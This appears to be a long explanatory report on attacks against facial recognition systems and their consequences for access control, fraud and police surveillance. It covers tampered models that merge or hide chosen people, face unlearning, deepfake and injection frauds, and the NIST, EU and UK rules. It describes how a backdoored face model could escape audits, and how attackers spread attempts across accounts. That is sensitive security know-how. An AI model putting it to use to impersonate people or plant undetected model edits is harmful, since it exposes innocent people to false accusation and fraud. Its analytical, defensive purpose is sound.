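The repetition by Khan and colleagues supports the original finding, but it used the same older extractor and training data. *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* (Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it examined several leading pretrained systems. Their embeddings lay close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which made Weight Surgery less effective, plausibly because each removed direction then contains a larger share of the information about every face, so the edit is less precise.

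Bowditch and colleagues also found a way for the attacker to get around this obstacle, and they describe the structure of these systems as a weak defence. The success rates on FaceNet may not carry over to a current product, but an operator cannot assume that a newer extractor is immune.

Getting photos of the targets is a minor obstacle. The impostor has plenty of their own, and Anna's may be on social media. If ten photos of her have a pairwise similarity of 0.77 and scatter randomly around her true centre, their average is only about 10 degrees from it, compared with about 29 degrees for a single photo. The main obstacle is access to the weights. Most people who might want to fool a door camera don't have it, but a dishonest supplier or an employee who maintains the system might.

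### Forgetting people on purpose

Some researchers want to make people unrecognisable because data protection law may require an operator to forget someone who asks. An open-set model would still recognise the person after the operator deleted their photos and retrained it, so the operator has to change the embedding space.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested how well this works in *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026). They trained an extractor on 100,000 people from WebFace4M, a set of about 4.2 million photos, then picked 1,000 other people for it to forget. None of these people were in the training data, so the extractor was already equivalent to one retrained without their photos. It still matched two photos of the same person from this group 91.2% of the time at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

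Weight Surgery would not suit this task because each shattered person uses up one direction, and a 512-dimensional space would run out of directions long before the thousandth person. Öztürk and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole network with an extra term in the training loss. They first removed near-duplicate photos, then used 80% of each person's remaining photos to train the network to forget that person and the other 20% to test whether the forgetting carried over to new photos.

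They compared seven methods, three of them new. The two most successful were hard dispersion, an existing method, and the orthonormal frame, a new one. Hard dispersion pushes each photo away from the most similar other photo of the same person. The orthonormal frame gives every photo its own fixed target direction, nearly at right angles to all the other targets, and trains the network to move the photo there. The table shows how often each model accepted genuine matches at an FMR of one in 10,000.

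| Photos compared | Original model | Hard dispersion | Orthonormal frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, photos used for forgetting | 91.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Forgotten people, new photos | 91.2% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Others, in the original training data | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Others, not in the training data | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.2% |

The orthonormal frame erased the photos it was trained on almost perfectly, but about one in ten comparisons between two new photos still succeeded. At an FMR of one in 100, 38% succeeded, compared with 33% for hard dispersion. Someone who is no longer recognised at a strict threshold may therefore still be recognisable to a police force that uses a lower one.

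Old galleries are another weakness. If an operator already knows which photos belong to one person, it can average their embeddings into a single template. Averaging raised the share of matching new photos from 1% to 27% with the orthonormal frame, and from 12% to 95% with another of the new methods. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that operators must delete the old templates as well as change the model.

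Forgetting also makes the network worse at recognizing everyone else, mostly in searches. On the original network, the orthonormal frame reduced the share of correct identifications among people from the training data from 90.2% to 69.4%, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of one in 10,000. With 5,000 people to forget, the share was 44.7%. The loss was much smaller on the largest network in the study, a vision transformer, where forgetting 1,000 people reduced the share from 100% to 98.2%.

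These experiments also show that current types of extractor can be altered to treat chosen people differently, on a much larger scale than Weight Surgery allows. They took more effort because they required fine-tuning the network on a large dataset. The goal was only shattering, but some of the experiments also produced false matches.

### Telling a privacy edit from an attack

Hard dispersion pushes photos of one person apart without controlling where they go, and some end up close to photos of other forgotten people. At a threshold meant to give an FMR of one in 10,000, two different forgotten people matched in 1.2% of comparisons. With the centroid push, which drives each photo away from the person's average, the rate was 26.5%. These privacy measures can therefore cause identity replacement among the people who asked to be forgotten. The orthonormal frame did not have this side effect.

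An auditor examining such a model has much the same problem as one looking for Weight Surgery, because either model can perform well on standard tests while treating a small, unknown group of people differently. Öztürk and colleagues note that detecting changes to a working model matters for both backdoors and forgetting.

An outsider who knows how the original model's scores were distributed might detect forgetting by measuring the same distributions on the model in service, without knowing who has been forgotten. Hard dispersion shifted the scores by a total of 0.015 in cosine similarity, and the orthonormal frame shifted them by 0.10. The smaller shift would be easier to miss. Hard dispersion also disturbed other people less, so an operator who chooses it for the sake of users also makes the change harder to audit.

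Even a clear shift does not show the motive. Someone the system no longer recognises may have made a lawful request, or may be on a watchlist and have bribed a technician. One reader of Schneier's article suggested that an intelligence agency might shatter its own undercover officers to keep them from turning up in police investigations, which the agency and the police could judge very differently.

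Merging should be easier to judge than forgetting, since no privacy request requires two people to share an identity, and a merge can also attach one person's recorded sightings to another. But making a model forget someone can merge identities by accident, so a sudden match between two strangers doesn't prove an attack. To tell the difference, an auditor would need the original model, a list of the people the operator meant to forget, and photos of them for testing. To provide these, the operator would have to keep photos of people who had asked it to delete their faces.

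## Consequences for access control

A false match gives an intruder any access that the victim's face would have granted, whether the attack used a lookalike, a mask or an edited model. The damage depends on what that access covers and which other barriers remain.

### What one false acceptance opens

Suppose Ben gets the office system to accept him as Anna. The door opens, and he can go wherever her permissions allow. The remaining barriers are a receptionist, colleagues who know Anna, and inner doors that need a card or key.

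Requiring a card as well as a face at the outer door makes a false match much less likely. Without a card, the system has to search for the face among all employees. With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000, a random stranger has about a 9.5% chance of matching somebody. With a card, the system compares the face only with the cardholder's, so even a stranger who has stolen a card has only a 0.01% chance of matching.

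An attacker must have physical possession of a phone to unlock it with face recognition. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID below one in a million, though it is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode. An intruder who unlocks the phone can read messages and open any app that doesn't require a separate login, which may include the email account used to reset other passwords. Changing the passcode or erasing the phone still requires the current passcode.

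What a face can unlock on an Android phone depends on the hardware. Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics* describes three classes of sensor. Class 1 can only unlock the screen, Class 2 can also approve logins in apps, and Class 3 can also release cryptographic keys stored on the phone. 1P_Dave, who answers questions on the forum of the password manager 1Password, explains that most Android phones lack infrared or depth cameras, so photos or videos can fool their face unlock. 1Password therefore accepts only Class 3 sensors. A thief who uses a photo to unlock a phone with a weaker sensor still can't get into the password manager.

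At a border gate, an impostor also needs the victim's passport or a good forgery. A watchlist search by name may not help, because it checks the victim's name, which is probably not on the list. An officer watching the gates may still notice something wrong, and a fingerprint check would catch most impostors.

One false acceptance at the border could also have a lasting effect. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets the technical rules for the Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU. The decision allows officials to replace a stored photo after a successful match if the photo is poor or was copied from a passport chip. An impostor who passes once might therefore have their own face stored as the new reference, and the system could then reject the real passport holder.

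An attacker faces the fewest barriers when a bank checks applicants' faces remotely. The attacker doesn't have to travel or get past a guard, and the person being impersonated may not learn of an account in their name until a lender or the police contact them. The bank can still check the identity document and monitor payments.

The face check may also be weaker than the FMR suggests. A bank that has never met Anna compares the selfie with the photo on the identity card the applicant sent. If a forger has put their own photo on the card, both pictures show the same person, so a stricter threshold would not help. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces".

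### Five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts

An attacker who does not care whose account opens can spread the attempts over many accounts. Suppose that an online service has 10,000 accounts and an FMR of one in 10,000, and the attacker tries five different strangers' faces on each account. If the attempts are independent, the chance of opening any one account is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5 ≈ 0.0005

The attacker can therefore expect to open 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5 accounts. The chance that all 50,000 attempts fail is only 0.7%.

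The table shows how the result changes with the settings.

| Attempts per account | FMR | Other requirement | Accounts opened on average | Chance of opening at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | None | 50 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 99.5 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | None | 0.5 | 39% |
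| 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | A security key, which the attacker has stolen for 1 account in 100 | 0.05 | 5% |

A limit of five attempts per account protects each account well but the service as a whole poorly, because an attacker can spread attempts across many accounts without reaching the limit on any of them. The service therefore also has to count failures across accounts, for example by device or internet address.

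The row with 100 attempts shows the most that NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) permit. They allow ten consecutive failures if the system has an adequate liveness check, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and require face login to be switched off after 100 failures. The delays add up to about 45 minutes per account, but a program could attack many accounts at once. Because the limit applies to consecutive failures, a successful login by the real user presumably resets the count. An attacker who made five attempts a day on accounts that their owners use daily could then make 150 attempts per account in a month, enough to open about 149 of the 10,000 accounts.

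In this example, a stricter threshold and a physical key each reduce the expected number of accounts the attacker opens a hundredfold. But the stricter threshold also rejects more honest users, and the key still helps when the attacker has photos of the account holders.

NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of attempts with an imitation of the right person should succeed. That limit is 700 times a false match rate of one in 10,000. If attacks succeeded at that rate, an attacker who made five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 700 of them if a photo that fails once always fails, and about 3,000 if every attempt were independent. If the attacker had stolen the keys for only one account in 100, those numbers would fall to about 7 and 30.

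An attacker can only work at this scale if the comparison happens on a central server and they can submit images remotely, as in an injection attack. To do the same to 10,000 phones, they would need to have all of them. NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's own device for this reason. The calculation uses random faces, but master faces would raise the attacker's chances.

### What the rules require

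NIST's guidelines for US government online services allow face recognition for login only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a security key. Services must always offer a non-biometric alternative. NIST gives several reasons, including that the false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation and that faces are not secret, since anyone can photograph them.

The false match rate must be at most one in 10,000; Biometric Update reports that the limit used to be one in 1,000. The new limit applies to each demographic group separately, but the service has to use one threshold for everybody. The threshold must therefore be strict enough for the group with the highest false match rate, which makes it stricter than necessary for the others.

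The volume on remote identity checks in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also requires providers to look for virtual cameras and manipulated images. It sets the same 7% ceiling for imitations but makes it mandatory. The limit for documents is looser, with automated checks allowed to accept up to 10% of forged ones. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new guidelines, including the detection of injection attacks.

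The limits vary widely between uses:

| Use | Highest permitted FMR | Highest FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Remote identity check (NIST) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Login (NIST) | 1 in 10,000 | 5% (recommended) |
| Android phone | 1 in 50,000 | 10% (recommended) |
| EU Entry/Exit System | 1 in 2,000 | 1% |

A border has a looser limit than a phone, but the traveller must also have a matching passport and risks arrest. The border limit dates from 2019, and many algorithms could now meet a stricter one if the photos are good. In NIST's October 2026 results, when visa photos were compared with border photos, the median algorithm met the EU's limit on rejections even with an FMR limit 500 times as strict. It did not when both were border photos.

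The European Commission requires accuracy measurements at least monthly on data from real travellers. To measure the false match rate (FMR), the system compares a traveller with randomly chosen other people, so the figure does not cover impostors who choose a lookalike's passport. The measurement of wrongly rejected travellers assumes that everyone is who they claim to be, so an impostor who passes the gate would count as a correct match. The Commission acknowledges that impostors may be among the travellers measured.

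For phones, the Android Open Source Project also limits how often imitations may be accepted. The overall acceptance rate for imitations can be up to 7% in Class 3, 20% in Class 2 and 30% in Class 1. Class 1 and 2 phones must ask for a stronger check, such as the PIN, after three failed attempts. They must also require the PIN at least once a day, while Class 3 phones must require it at least every 72 hours.

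In its testing instructions, the Android Open Source Project recommends enough attempts for a margin of error of five percentage points, so a phone that passes with a measured rate of 7% could have a true rate of 12%. The tests use copies of the owner's face, not the kind of patterned accessories studied by Tong et al. and Chen et al.

### Fraud cases

Police and courts have described several frauds against remote face checks. In some, the fraudsters changed the reference picture. Hong Kong police arrested eight people accused of pasting deepfake images onto identity cards that their owners had reported lost. According to the South China Morning Post, 30 of 44 recorded attempts to open bank accounts succeeded, and the group laundered more than HK$1 million (about US$129,000).

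Another Hong Kong group allegedly used a method similar to passport morphing. Police told the South China Morning Post that between September 2024 and April 2025 its members blended their own features into the photos on lost identity cards, then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. Officers arrested 22 people on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud and of laundering more than HK$190 million (US$24.4 million). Many of them held dummy accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*.

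Other fraudsters changed the selfie or video instead. A Dutch court heard that a man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. DutchNews' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that he used doctored images of his own face and identity documents from social media and from people who had answered an advert for a flat. NIST allows providers to search new applicants' faces against existing customers to find duplicates. Such a search might have caught him, unless the doctored images were different enough for the software to classify them as different people.

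Early attempts at swapping faces often failed. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* describes a 2023 case in which a Hong Kong group used stolen identity cards to open 54 bank accounts and apply for up to 90 loans, four of which were granted. The group tried a face-swapping program when an application required face recognition, but police said this worked only once, so most of the 54 accounts can't be evidence that the group defeated a face check.

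Face swapping also failed in Spain, where police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which let the holder sign documents with legal effect. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he changed his face during live video calls and used a lighting rig to imitate security features on forged documents. The software glitched and briefly showed his real face to the verification camera.

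The largest number comes from Jiaozhou in China, where police described an injection attack that a group allegedly used to register and sell more than 80,000 accounts. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that the group bought names, identity numbers and photos for less than two dollars per person. It animated the photos so that the faces blinked and moved, then fed the videos into social media and video apps through virtual camera software. These were not bank accounts, so the number is weak evidence of how often the same method would get past a bank.

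None of these groups reportedly relied on a chance match or a tampered model. This makes economic sense, because a stolen identity costs two dollars, far less than access to a supplier's training data. But known cases are a biased sample, because bank fraud leaves payments to trace and customers who complain, while someone who enters an office as another, authorized person may leave only a normal entry in the door log.

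### A face cannot be reissued

A person can't replace their face the way they can replace a stolen password, so the photos an impostor used remain useful against every other system that recognises that person.

Operators can make the stored templates replaceable. In a simple version, the system applies a secret rotation to every embedding before storing it. Rotation leaves the angles between embeddings unchanged, so the similarity scores stay the same. If a thief copies the templates, the operator switches to a new rotation and the stolen copies no longer match anything. NIST notes that such schemes exist but few are available. Replaceable templates would not stop an attacker who has a photo of an enrolled person, because the system would apply the new rotation to the photo just as it does to the person's real face.

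Enrolling Anna again fixes a false reference picture in the gallery or a template that an attacker has gradually shifted. It does not help against Weight Surgery, in which case the operator would have to replace the model. Until the cause is known, the safest course is to switch off face access for Anna and give her a card or key.

### When the log names the victim

After Ben's visit, the log records Anna as entering the office at, say, 2:10 a.m. If something is missing the next day, she is the obvious suspect. Her employer may point out that the system confuses strangers only once in 10,000 comparisons, but that rate does not include deliberate attacks.

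To contest the entry, Anna needs more than the log's name and time:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Image from the door camera | Whether someone else was standing there |
| Similarity score and threshold | Whether the match was close to the limit |
| Liveness result and camera identifier | Signs of a photo, a screen or an injected video |
| Enrolment history | Who added or replaced her reference picture, and when |
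| Exact copy of the model in use that night | Whether the match can be reproduced, and whether a clean model disagrees |
| Other attempts around that time | Whether someone tried several faces or accounts |
| Separate CCTV, card records, phone location | Whether Anna was somewhere else |

A person who disputes an entry logged under her name should first ask the operator to preserve the records, since many systems delete or overwrite them. The camera image is the most useful. If it plainly shows someone else, that nearly settles who entered, and the other records help explain why the system accepted the stranger. If the stranger looks ordinary but got a high match score, that suggests a tampered model or a wrong reference picture, and an examiner can compare the same two images using a clean model from another supplier. If the stranger is wearing a conspicuous pattern, that suggests an adversarial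 accessory or a backdoor.

If the image shows Anna's face, it is harder for her to argue that she wasn't there. Someone may have shown the camera a photo or video of her, or it may have captured an identical twin, but the image could also be of Anna herself. The most important evidence then comes from outside the face recognition system, such as CCTV that shows the whole person or a record of Anna logging in from home.

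The person named in the log may be the insider in a FIBA or all-to-one attack, even if someone else is proven to have entered. Investigators should therefore check that person's original enrolment picture for a pattern. If the face is bare, an attack of this kind is less likely.

Privacy rules can make a dispute harder to resolve. NIST allows systems to use login images to update a template, or for research if the user consents, but requires them to erase the images and any biometric data derived from them immediately afterwards. Erasing them limits what a thief could steal but also removes the picture that could clear Anna. An operator can reduce this conflict between privacy and evidence by keeping a separate CCTV recording of the door for a fixed period, along with the score, threshold and model version if the law permits.

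For accounts opened remotely, NIST requires the provider to notify the person whose identity it has checked. The notice must name the service, give the date, and explain what to do if the recipient did not take part in the check. Providers also need an accessible complaints process and a way for victims to report fraud. The victim should ask for the uploaded card image, the selfie or video, the phone number and the device details. If the fraudster altered the card, comparing the uploaded image with the genuine card can expose the forgery.

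The notice helps only if it reaches the victim. NIST allows providers to send it to a confirmed postal address or phone number, but fraudsters may control the phone. The Hong Kong group from 2023 registered more than 30 prepaid SIM cards with stolen identity cards, and the Spanish suspect used over 320 phone lines, many in stolen names. A letter to the address in official records is slower but more likely to reach the victim.

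## Consequences for surveillance

Anna can dispute an entry in a door log. But a street camera may compare her face with thousands of others without her knowing, and she may never find out about a mistake. The harm depends on what the police or a shop use the match for.

### Alerts, recordings and linked sightings

In live recognition, the system compares every passing face with a watchlist and sends an alert if a score exceeds the threshold. London's Metropolitan Police do this with cameras on vans and lampposts. A trained operator monitors the feed while officers wait nearby. If a face matches nobody, the system deletes its biometric data immediately, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case against the force. If the system wrongly matches somebody, officers may stop an innocent person, and they have to decide whether to do so before that person walks away.

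Police also search recordings. They may compare a still of an unknown burglar with custody photos, or look for a known suspect's face in hours of footage. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a surveillance newsletter, mentions that French police are using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. If the software confuses two people in such a search, police record the burglar's movements in an innocent person's file. Someone could cause this on purpose by walking past cameras in an adversarial accessory designed to make them match the victim.

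A model edited with Weight Surgery would have the same effect without an accessory, but merging would not hide a wanted person from live cameras. If Ben is on the watchlist and someone has merged him with Anna, the system raises an alert for both of them. Shattering is more useful to a wanted person trying to avoid detection.

Software can also link sightings of an unidentified person. It compares each new face with earlier ones and groups matches in one record, with times and places. If the police later identify the person in one sighting, they will probably apply that name to the whole record. A false link puts two people's sightings in the same record, so one of them may appear to have visited a clinic, a protest or a crime scene that only the other went to.

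Linking 10,000 sightings to one another means comparing about 50 million pairs. If nearly all of those pairs show different people, a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million produces about 50 false links.

One bad picture can cause software to merge two people's records. Suppose the embeddings of a clear picture of Anna and a picture of a stranger are 80 degrees apart, and the embedding of a blurred picture lies midway between them, 40 degrees from each. The clear picture and the stranger's picture score only 0.17 against each other, but the blurred picture scores 0.77 against both, which is above a threshold of 0.70. Software that accepts any single link will put all three in one record. If Anna and the stranger each have 20 sightings, any of 400 pairs could join their records. A stricter rule, such as comparing each new face with the average of a record, prevents many of these mergers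 but more often splits one person's record in two.

A merged record sometimes contains an impossible journey, such as sightings in Croydon and Wembley five minutes apart, but this exposes the error only if someone looks for it.

### Why rare errors can make up half the alerts

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of people on the watchlist and raises a false alert for one in 10,000 of the others. It then produces 9 true alerts (10 × 0.9) and about 10 false ones (99,990 × 0.0001), so more than half of the alerts are wrong.

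In general, if N people pass, W of them are on the watchlist, d is the share of those the system detects and f is the false alert rate for everyone else, then

share of alerts that are correct = (W × d) / (W × d + (N − W) × f)

The share of wanted people in the crowd matters as much as the quality of the software:

| On the watchlist, out of 100,000 | False alert rate for the others | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
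|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

### The Met's figures for 2026

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of live face recognition from 6 January to 16 October. The rows add up to about 295 deployments, 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Police confirmed 17 alerts as false. These totals are approximate because a few rows are incomplete.

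Whether 17 is a lot depends on what one divides it by.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| False alerts ÷ faces seen | 0.0004%, or 1 in 270,000 |
| False alerts ÷ all alerts | 0.6%, or 1 in 170 |
| Alerts without an arrest ÷ all alerts | 48% |

The Met divides by faces. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, its previous annual report gave a false alert rate of 0.0003%. The local news site South East Londoner divided by alerts instead and found a fall from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, looked at everyone the system had flagged and objected that most of them were not wanted for arrest. (A watchlist can also include missing people, for example.)

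Dividing false alerts by faces scanned gives the risk to a passer-by, while dividing them by total alerts is more useful to an officer deciding how far to trust one. The two rates can differ greatly on a single day. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The Met's table gives the false alert rate as 0.028%, which is the share of faces, whereas the share of alerts is about 17%.

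The Met had about 62 alerts per 100,000 faces, including 0.4 false ones. It did much better than the worked example because its false alert rate was 27 times lower and true alerts were almost seven times as common. The threshold was 0.64 at every deployment, and the watchlist had about 15,000 to 19,000 entries. With watchlists of that size, the approximation N × FMR gives roughly one false match in five billion comparisons.

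The record has gaps, however. The Met counts about 50 further alerts as true but "unconfirmed", probably because officers did not stop the person. If all of them were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%. The number of faces is an estimate, and someone who walks past twice presumably counts twice. Nobody knows how many wanted people passed without an alert, so the table has no figure to compare with the 90% detection rate in the example.

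Cameras can also have a low false alert rate without finding anyone. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. They had one false match, a better rate per face than the Met's, but live recognition did not lead directly to any arrests.

Crow's Nest reports that the Met will install permanent live cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026. The year's four deployments at Oxford Circus produced 38 alerts from about 152,000 faces, or 25 per 100,000, less than half the Met's average. If the permanent cameras scanned 100,000 faces a day and the false alert rate stayed the same, they would produce about 130 false alerts a year. Roughly one alert in 70 would be false, compared with one in 170 across the city.

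### After a false alert from the police

On 23 February 2024, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photo of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers near London Bridge stopped him and asked him to prove his identity. According to South East Londoner, they held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints even though he showed them several identity documents. When he refused, they threatened to arrest him.

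Thompson's case shows how hard it can be to disprove a match. Brothers often look alike, so comparing the two pictures may have strengthened the officers' suspicion. An encounter like this counts as one false alert in the statistics, as does one where an officer looks at both pictures and lets the person walk on.

The BBC reports that none of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2024–25 report led to an arrest. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the result was not statistically significant.

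### After a false alert in a shop

Shop staff usually have less training than police officers, and the person they confront may have no clear way to appeal. The best-documented case involves the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing.

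The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, did not monitor how often it was wrong, and filled the gallery with low-quality pictures, some from security cameras and employees' phones.

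One enrolled picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. No shoplifter could have visited that many stores in that time, so most of the alerts must have been false. The picture had the same effect as a master face, though nobody had designed it as one. A blurred image contains little information about the person in it, and its embedding can fall in a region where it matches many strangers.

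Rite Aid settled the case and disputed the allegations. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

British shops have had similar problems, sometimes because of human error. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains stores in the Manchester area told Danielle Horan to leave after alerts from Facewatch, a company that runs a shared watchlist for retailers. The software had recognised her correctly, but somebody had put her on the watchlist for stealing toilet rolls she had paid for. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert about a different customer. Sainsbury's said the technology had worked and staff had approached the wrong person.

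A more accurate model would not have helped either of them. Horan's case also shows that a shared watchlist can spread one shop's false accusation against a customer to other shops.

Shops can also have far fewer wanted people among their visitors than the streets the Met chooses. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner reported in 2025 on a trial in 25 supermarkets, where cameras scanned faces about 226 million times and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them. If the other 534 were all false, the system raised one false alert per 420,000 scans, a lower rate than the Met's, but 31% of its alerts were wrong. The comparison with the Met is rough, because the system may have scanned each shopper several times. The supermarkets required two trained employees to confirm each match, but staff in Rotorua still mistook a woman for someone on the watchlist and confronted her.

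### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time face identification in public places since February 2025. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output.

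The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage or use by shops, which have to comply with data protection law. The Act treats remote identification systems that it does not ban as high-risk, and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule has a large gap, because EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

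The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the new date covers biometrics. According to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, the Council approved the change on 29 June, and the only remaining step was publication in the EU's Official Journal. The delay also applies to a rule that requires police to get approval within 48 hours for many searches of recorded footage.

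A second reviewer catches fewer of the first reviewer's errors than if their mistakes were independent, because both look at the same two pictures. A pair of brothers that fools one reviewer will often fool the other. If each reviewer overlooks 10% of false matches, 1% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, so the actual share is higher than that.

### The law in Britain

Britain has no specific law on live face recognition, so the courts have judged whether police policies are clear enough to justify the intrusion on people's rights. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policy did not set clear limits on whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras.

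Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Met's September 2024 policy and lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice found that the policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval. The court concluded that the policy leaves officers some discretion but does not let them act arbitrarily.

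The ruling does not establish that the technology is accurate or worthwhile. The claimants had neither argued that the policy was disproportionate nor brought a claim under equality law, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

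The Home Office consulted between December 2025 and February 2026 on a dedicated legal framework for police face recognition. In June, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups wanted the Met to stop its deployments until Parliament had legislated.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audits police forces. It found that compliance was inconsistent across five forces, and better for live recognition than for searches of recorded images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Searches of recorded images get less public attention because they don't involve a visible police van. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police had paused live recognition after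 identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### What the two sides argue

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley credits the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests, including people wanted for rape and domestic abuse. He also says they produced only 12 false alerts in a year when they scanned over three million faces. In June he argued that policing "will fail" unless police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

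The Met also cites a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras fixed to street furniture. SC Media reports that it led to 173 arrests from over 470,000 passers-by. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, crime in the area fell by 10.5% from a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because a comparison with the previous year doesn't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes, such as extra officers on the street.

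Civil liberties groups object to live facial recognition on grounds other than its error rate. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch objects that the cameras treat millions of innocent people as suspects and that Parliament has never passed a law to govern them. Even a perfectly accurate system would treat innocent people this way. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party politician, criticises the lack of transparency and a disproportionate effect on Black and brown communities.

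Better software would therefore settle only part of the dispute. The Met's figures are strong evidence against the claim that live alerts are mostly wrong, although that was true of its cameras in 2020. The figures don't address the objection that the Met scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest, or show how many of the people it arrested would have been found without the cameras.

### How an altered model could stay hidden

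All these figures are averages, and a model that confuses two chosen people hardly changes them. London has about nine million residents, who form some 40 trillion pairs. Merging Anna with Ben adds a false match for one of those pairs. An accuracy test with a few hundred volunteers will almost certainly include neither Anna nor Ben.

Suppose Ben is on the watchlist and officers stop Anna 20 times in the period covered by the Met's table. False alerts would rise from 17 to 37, but the rate per face would still be below one in 100,000, which the Met could truthfully describe as very low.

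Someone might notice that Anna keeps triggering alerts, but a sound model can also raise repeated false alerts for the same few people, as in the National Physical Laboratory's street test. If Ben and Anna look alike, officers will probably attribute the matches to resemblance, as with Thompson and his brother. If they look very different, the operator may dismiss each alert before anyone stops Anna, so she has no reason to complain.

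An attack is even less likely to be discovered in a search of recorded images. An officer who searches for Ben and finds Anna's picture among the candidates may discard it without asking why it scored so high, since wrong candidates are common.

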